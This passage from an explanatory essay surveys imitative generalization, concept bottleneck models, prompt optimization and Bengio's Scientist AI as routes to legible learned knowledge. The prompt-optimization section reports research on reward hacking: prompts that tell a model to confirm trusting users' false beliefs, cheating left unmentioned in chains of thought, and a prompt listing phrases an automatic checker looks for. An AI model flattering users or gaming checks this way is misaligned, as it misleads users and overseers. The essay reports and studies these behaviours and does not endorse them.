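Even a slight difference in fit can outweigh odds of 100 to 1, though. White ground is easier to recognise than a wolf-like face, so suppose the snow rule gives the correct labels a probability of 0.96. Over 1,000 photographs it gains 1,000 × ln(0.96/0.95), or about 10.5, which more than cancels the 4.6 from those odds. The snow rule now leads by about 350 to 1. Each husky on grass among the labelled photographs would divide that lead by about 24, so two would put the wolf description back in front. Human plausibility helps most when the data barely favour either hypothesis, and varied data are still worth having.

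No one could read thousands of instructions and apply each to 1,000 photographs, so trained models stand in for people during the search:

1. People compare instructions for plausibility, and judge how likely a label is if given instructions are true. Models train to imitate both kinds of judgment.
2. A computer uses those models to search for the best z, and retrains them on fresh human judgments as z changes.
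3. People read the winning z and label a random sample of the new photographs.
4. Another model trains to imitate those labels, and labels the rest.

The model in the last step works on the same kind of photograph it trained on, so it is people who generalise from snow to grass. But this guarantees only good average behaviour. In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate remedy.

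The method avoids one weakness of Zhu's audits, in which a system could give reasons unrelated to its verdicts. Here the search scores z by how well people predict with it, and people then use z to reach the verdicts on new cases. But z doesn't make the whole judgment explicit. A labeller who reads "looks quite like a wolf" still has to recognise a wolf-like face, and may be unable to say how they do it.

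### When the instructions get too long

Searching over hypotheses written as text is hard because a program can't improve a sentence by tiny adjustments, the way it can improve a network's weights. Barnes suggests having people write and revise hypotheses, then training a model to imitate how they do it.

A more serious problem is that some knowledge may not fit into a text of practical length. Barnes thinks explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples. Barnes also thinks people who look for features they can name may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people see well, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

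Christiano expected z to be roughly as large as the network it competes with, because the network's weights are already a compressed version of what can be learned from the data. A fairly small network with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up as much space as 200 million characters of text, or about 67,000 pages. The chick-sexing lesson fit on one page because it left out the rare types.

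Christiano proposed letting z be as long as a library and having people consult it through amplification or debate, so that nobody has to read more than a small part. The proposal therefore has the same problems as those methods, including long arguments with flaws that nobody can find. He later wrote in the comments that the problem is really hard and perhaps just restates the original one, since a competitive z "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network".

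### Labels on the parts of a network

Barnes also considers making z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. A person who accepts the notes can run the network on a new photograph, see that it has detected pointed ears and a fluffy coat, and conclude that the dog is a husky.

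This version deliberately leaves some parts as black boxes. A blind person labeling the photographs from text instructions alone would need to be told how to find edges from the brightness of single pixels, then shapes from edges, and so on. With a reliable ear detector, that person would need to know only that it detects ears. The notes can therefore be much shorter than a full account, but the ear detector remains an unexplained intuition.

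The notes can also be false. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the original photographs. Barnes hopes that people will notice this from their prior knowledge, since a person who sees that the "husky" output depends on the snow detector and not on ears, tail or coat will find the network implausible. But if the snow detector is mislabelled "white fluffy coat", the structure looks sensible, and the person would have to test the detector on a white dog indoors or an empty snowfield.

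Concept bottleneck models take a related approach, in which people choose the concepts in advance. One part of the network scores each concept in a picture, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and another part predicts the species from those scores alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tried this on 200 species of bird with 112 yes-or-no features. When they trained both parts together, the model misidentified about 20% of the birds, compared with 17% to 18% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary one.

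They also ran a test much like the husky one. They trained the models with each species against its own kind of background, then changed the backgrounds. Having to identify features such as wings and beaks first made the bottleneck model less dependent on the background. Its error rate still rose to about 48%, compared with about 63% for the ordinary network.

Other researchers later found that concept scores can carry hidden information. If the model scores "red wing" at 0.73 for one species and 0.71 for another, the second part can use the difference to tell them apart, even though that difference has nothing to do with the wing. Koh and colleagues' strictest version trained the second part on the true yes-or-no features, so it could not learn such a code, and it misidentified about 24% of the birds. In 2023, Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people struggle with explanations that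 involve many concepts, and suggested a limit of about 32, well below the bird model's 112.

### Rules proposed by a language model

Language models make the search through text easier, because they can propose sensible sentences instead of random ones. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model suggests concepts that might explain a few examples, and a program weights each suggestion by its prior times its likelihood. Imitative generalization maximises the logarithm of the same product. The prior is fitted to people's judgments in learning experiments with numbers and sets. The method is meant to predict what people will conclude, so it reproduces their mistakes as well as their good sense.

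*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes an agent that plays a game where the player must discover a secret rule about arrangements of blocks. The agent starts with an arrangement that obeys the rule and asks a language model for five possible rules in each of seven categories, such as colour or touching. One rule might be "there must be a red block touching a pyramid". The agent translates each rule into code, runs the code on the arrangements seen so far, and then asks about the arrangement it expects to be most informative. Anyone can check these rules against the examples, but the agent can't choose a rule the language model never proposes.

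It also matters who or what judges plausibility. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a hypothesis as plausible if a language model tends to generate it. This saves a great deal of human effort, but it replaces the human judgment that ruled out the snow rule with another network's intuition.

Readable programs seem to give up accuracy on some problems but not others. In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and colleagues compared two ways of solving puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. They trained two networks with the same architecture on the same problems, one to write a program for the rule and the other to fill in the answer directly. The networks solved different puzzles, with programs doing better where the rule needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, and direct answers doing better where it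 depended on a fuzzier visual impression. This is roughly what one would expect if only some judgments can be written down briefly.

### Prompts that contain what a system has learned

Developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Prompt optimization leaves the weights alone and rewrites the model's instructions, so whatever the process learns has to be written in those instructions. In a program called GEPA, a language model repeatedly revises the instructions based on how well they worked. *GEPA* (2025) reports that the resulting prompts beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six tasks.

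Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, used GEPA to expose bad behaviour that a reward encourages. In one of their three settings, the reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users and correcting sceptical users. The optimized prompt explicitly instructed the model to look through its memory of the user for signs of blind trust and, if it found any, to confirm the user's suspicions. Models that learned the same behaviour by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their chains of thought that they were sorting users by trust.

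In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating, and more reliably than the chains of thought did. The researchers had chosen forms of cheating that need no written reasoning, which favours the prompts. They then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions, which reduced cheating and generally preserved what had been learned legitimately.

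In two of the three settings, no readable prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, even though some of that reward came from cheating. Biddulph and colleagues suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words. They think a person could inspect a single prompt carefully, but they didn't test whether people catch the problems.

Prompt optimization also lacks half of the formula for imitative generalization, because it rewards instructions that work without scoring whether they are plausible. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt for computer tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the added text was lessons for particular named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson listed phrases that the automatic checker looks for in a program's output. A reader can see that these lines are closer to answers for specific tasks than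 to a general explanation of how to do the work.

A person can also understand every sentence of a prompt and still not foresee its effect, because the effect depends on a network that people can't read. *GEPA* describes a search for instructions that make a model worse at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. Adding distracting material such as trivia cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76% to 10%. Biddulph and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when leftover phrases in a cleaned prompt still led to some cheating.

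One reader of their post saw "big similarities to imitative generalization", and said they knew of no experiments on the original proposal.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a whole AI system, called a Scientist AI, around explicit hypotheses. The system would have no goals and would only estimate how likely an answer is to be true. One of its two parts would generate theories about causes, in ordinary or formal language, and the other would average over those theories to answer questions.

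The proposal gives shorter theories a higher prior, whereas imitative generalization relies on people's judgments of plausibility. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior. This could favor the wrong theory in the husky example. If the snow rule takes seven fewer bits to state than the wolf description, it starts out 128 (2⁷) times as likely. The lengths depend on the language used to state the theories, which the proposal doesn't specify. Averaging the theories' predictions provides some protection. If the two theories end up equally probable, the system gives a husky on grass a 50% chance of being a husky, which at least shows the user that the classification is uncertain.

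Averaging over all the theories takes too much computation, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result, another case of amortized inference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that these quick answers will generally be uninterpretable, even when the theories behind them are readable. It compares them to a physicist's intuition about how water flows, which is fast and useful but which the physicist can't put into words. A user could still ask for increasingly detailed explanations of an answer. Where no compact theory exists, the weights of a trained predictor could serve as the "theory", but only as a last resort.

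*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a network to answer a question. It can estimate a probability directly, or it can average over a few relevant written statements and show them to the user. Before training, another program has to mark every statement in the data as either an observation or something that somebody claimed, so that the system learns about the world and not just about what people say. The paper lists requirements for that program but has no finished algorithm. A summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, concedes that the system might withhold knowledge, which leaves part of the diamond owner's problem unsolved.

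Nobody has published results from a full Scientist AI, but Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether the two routes agree in ordinary language models. A typical question gave the track record of a news source and asked how likely one of its reports was to be true. In separate conversations, the model also estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful or careless. Suppose it says 70% for careful, 90% for a true report from a careful source and 50% from a careless one. Its direct answer should then be

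0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from this kind of calculation by less than two percentage points on average, and other models had larger gaps. The table covers only the questions where a model's two answers were at least as far apart as 50% and 62%. It gives the average error of each answer in log odds, so lower is better.

| Model | Questions | Error of direct answer | Error of answer through causes |
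|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

Spelling out the possible causes helped Gemini and hurt Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's mistakes came mainly from misjudging how likely each cause was, and that judgment is itself intuitive. These models had no Scientist AI training, and the questions named the possible causes, so they did not test whether the models could think of a good hypothesis.
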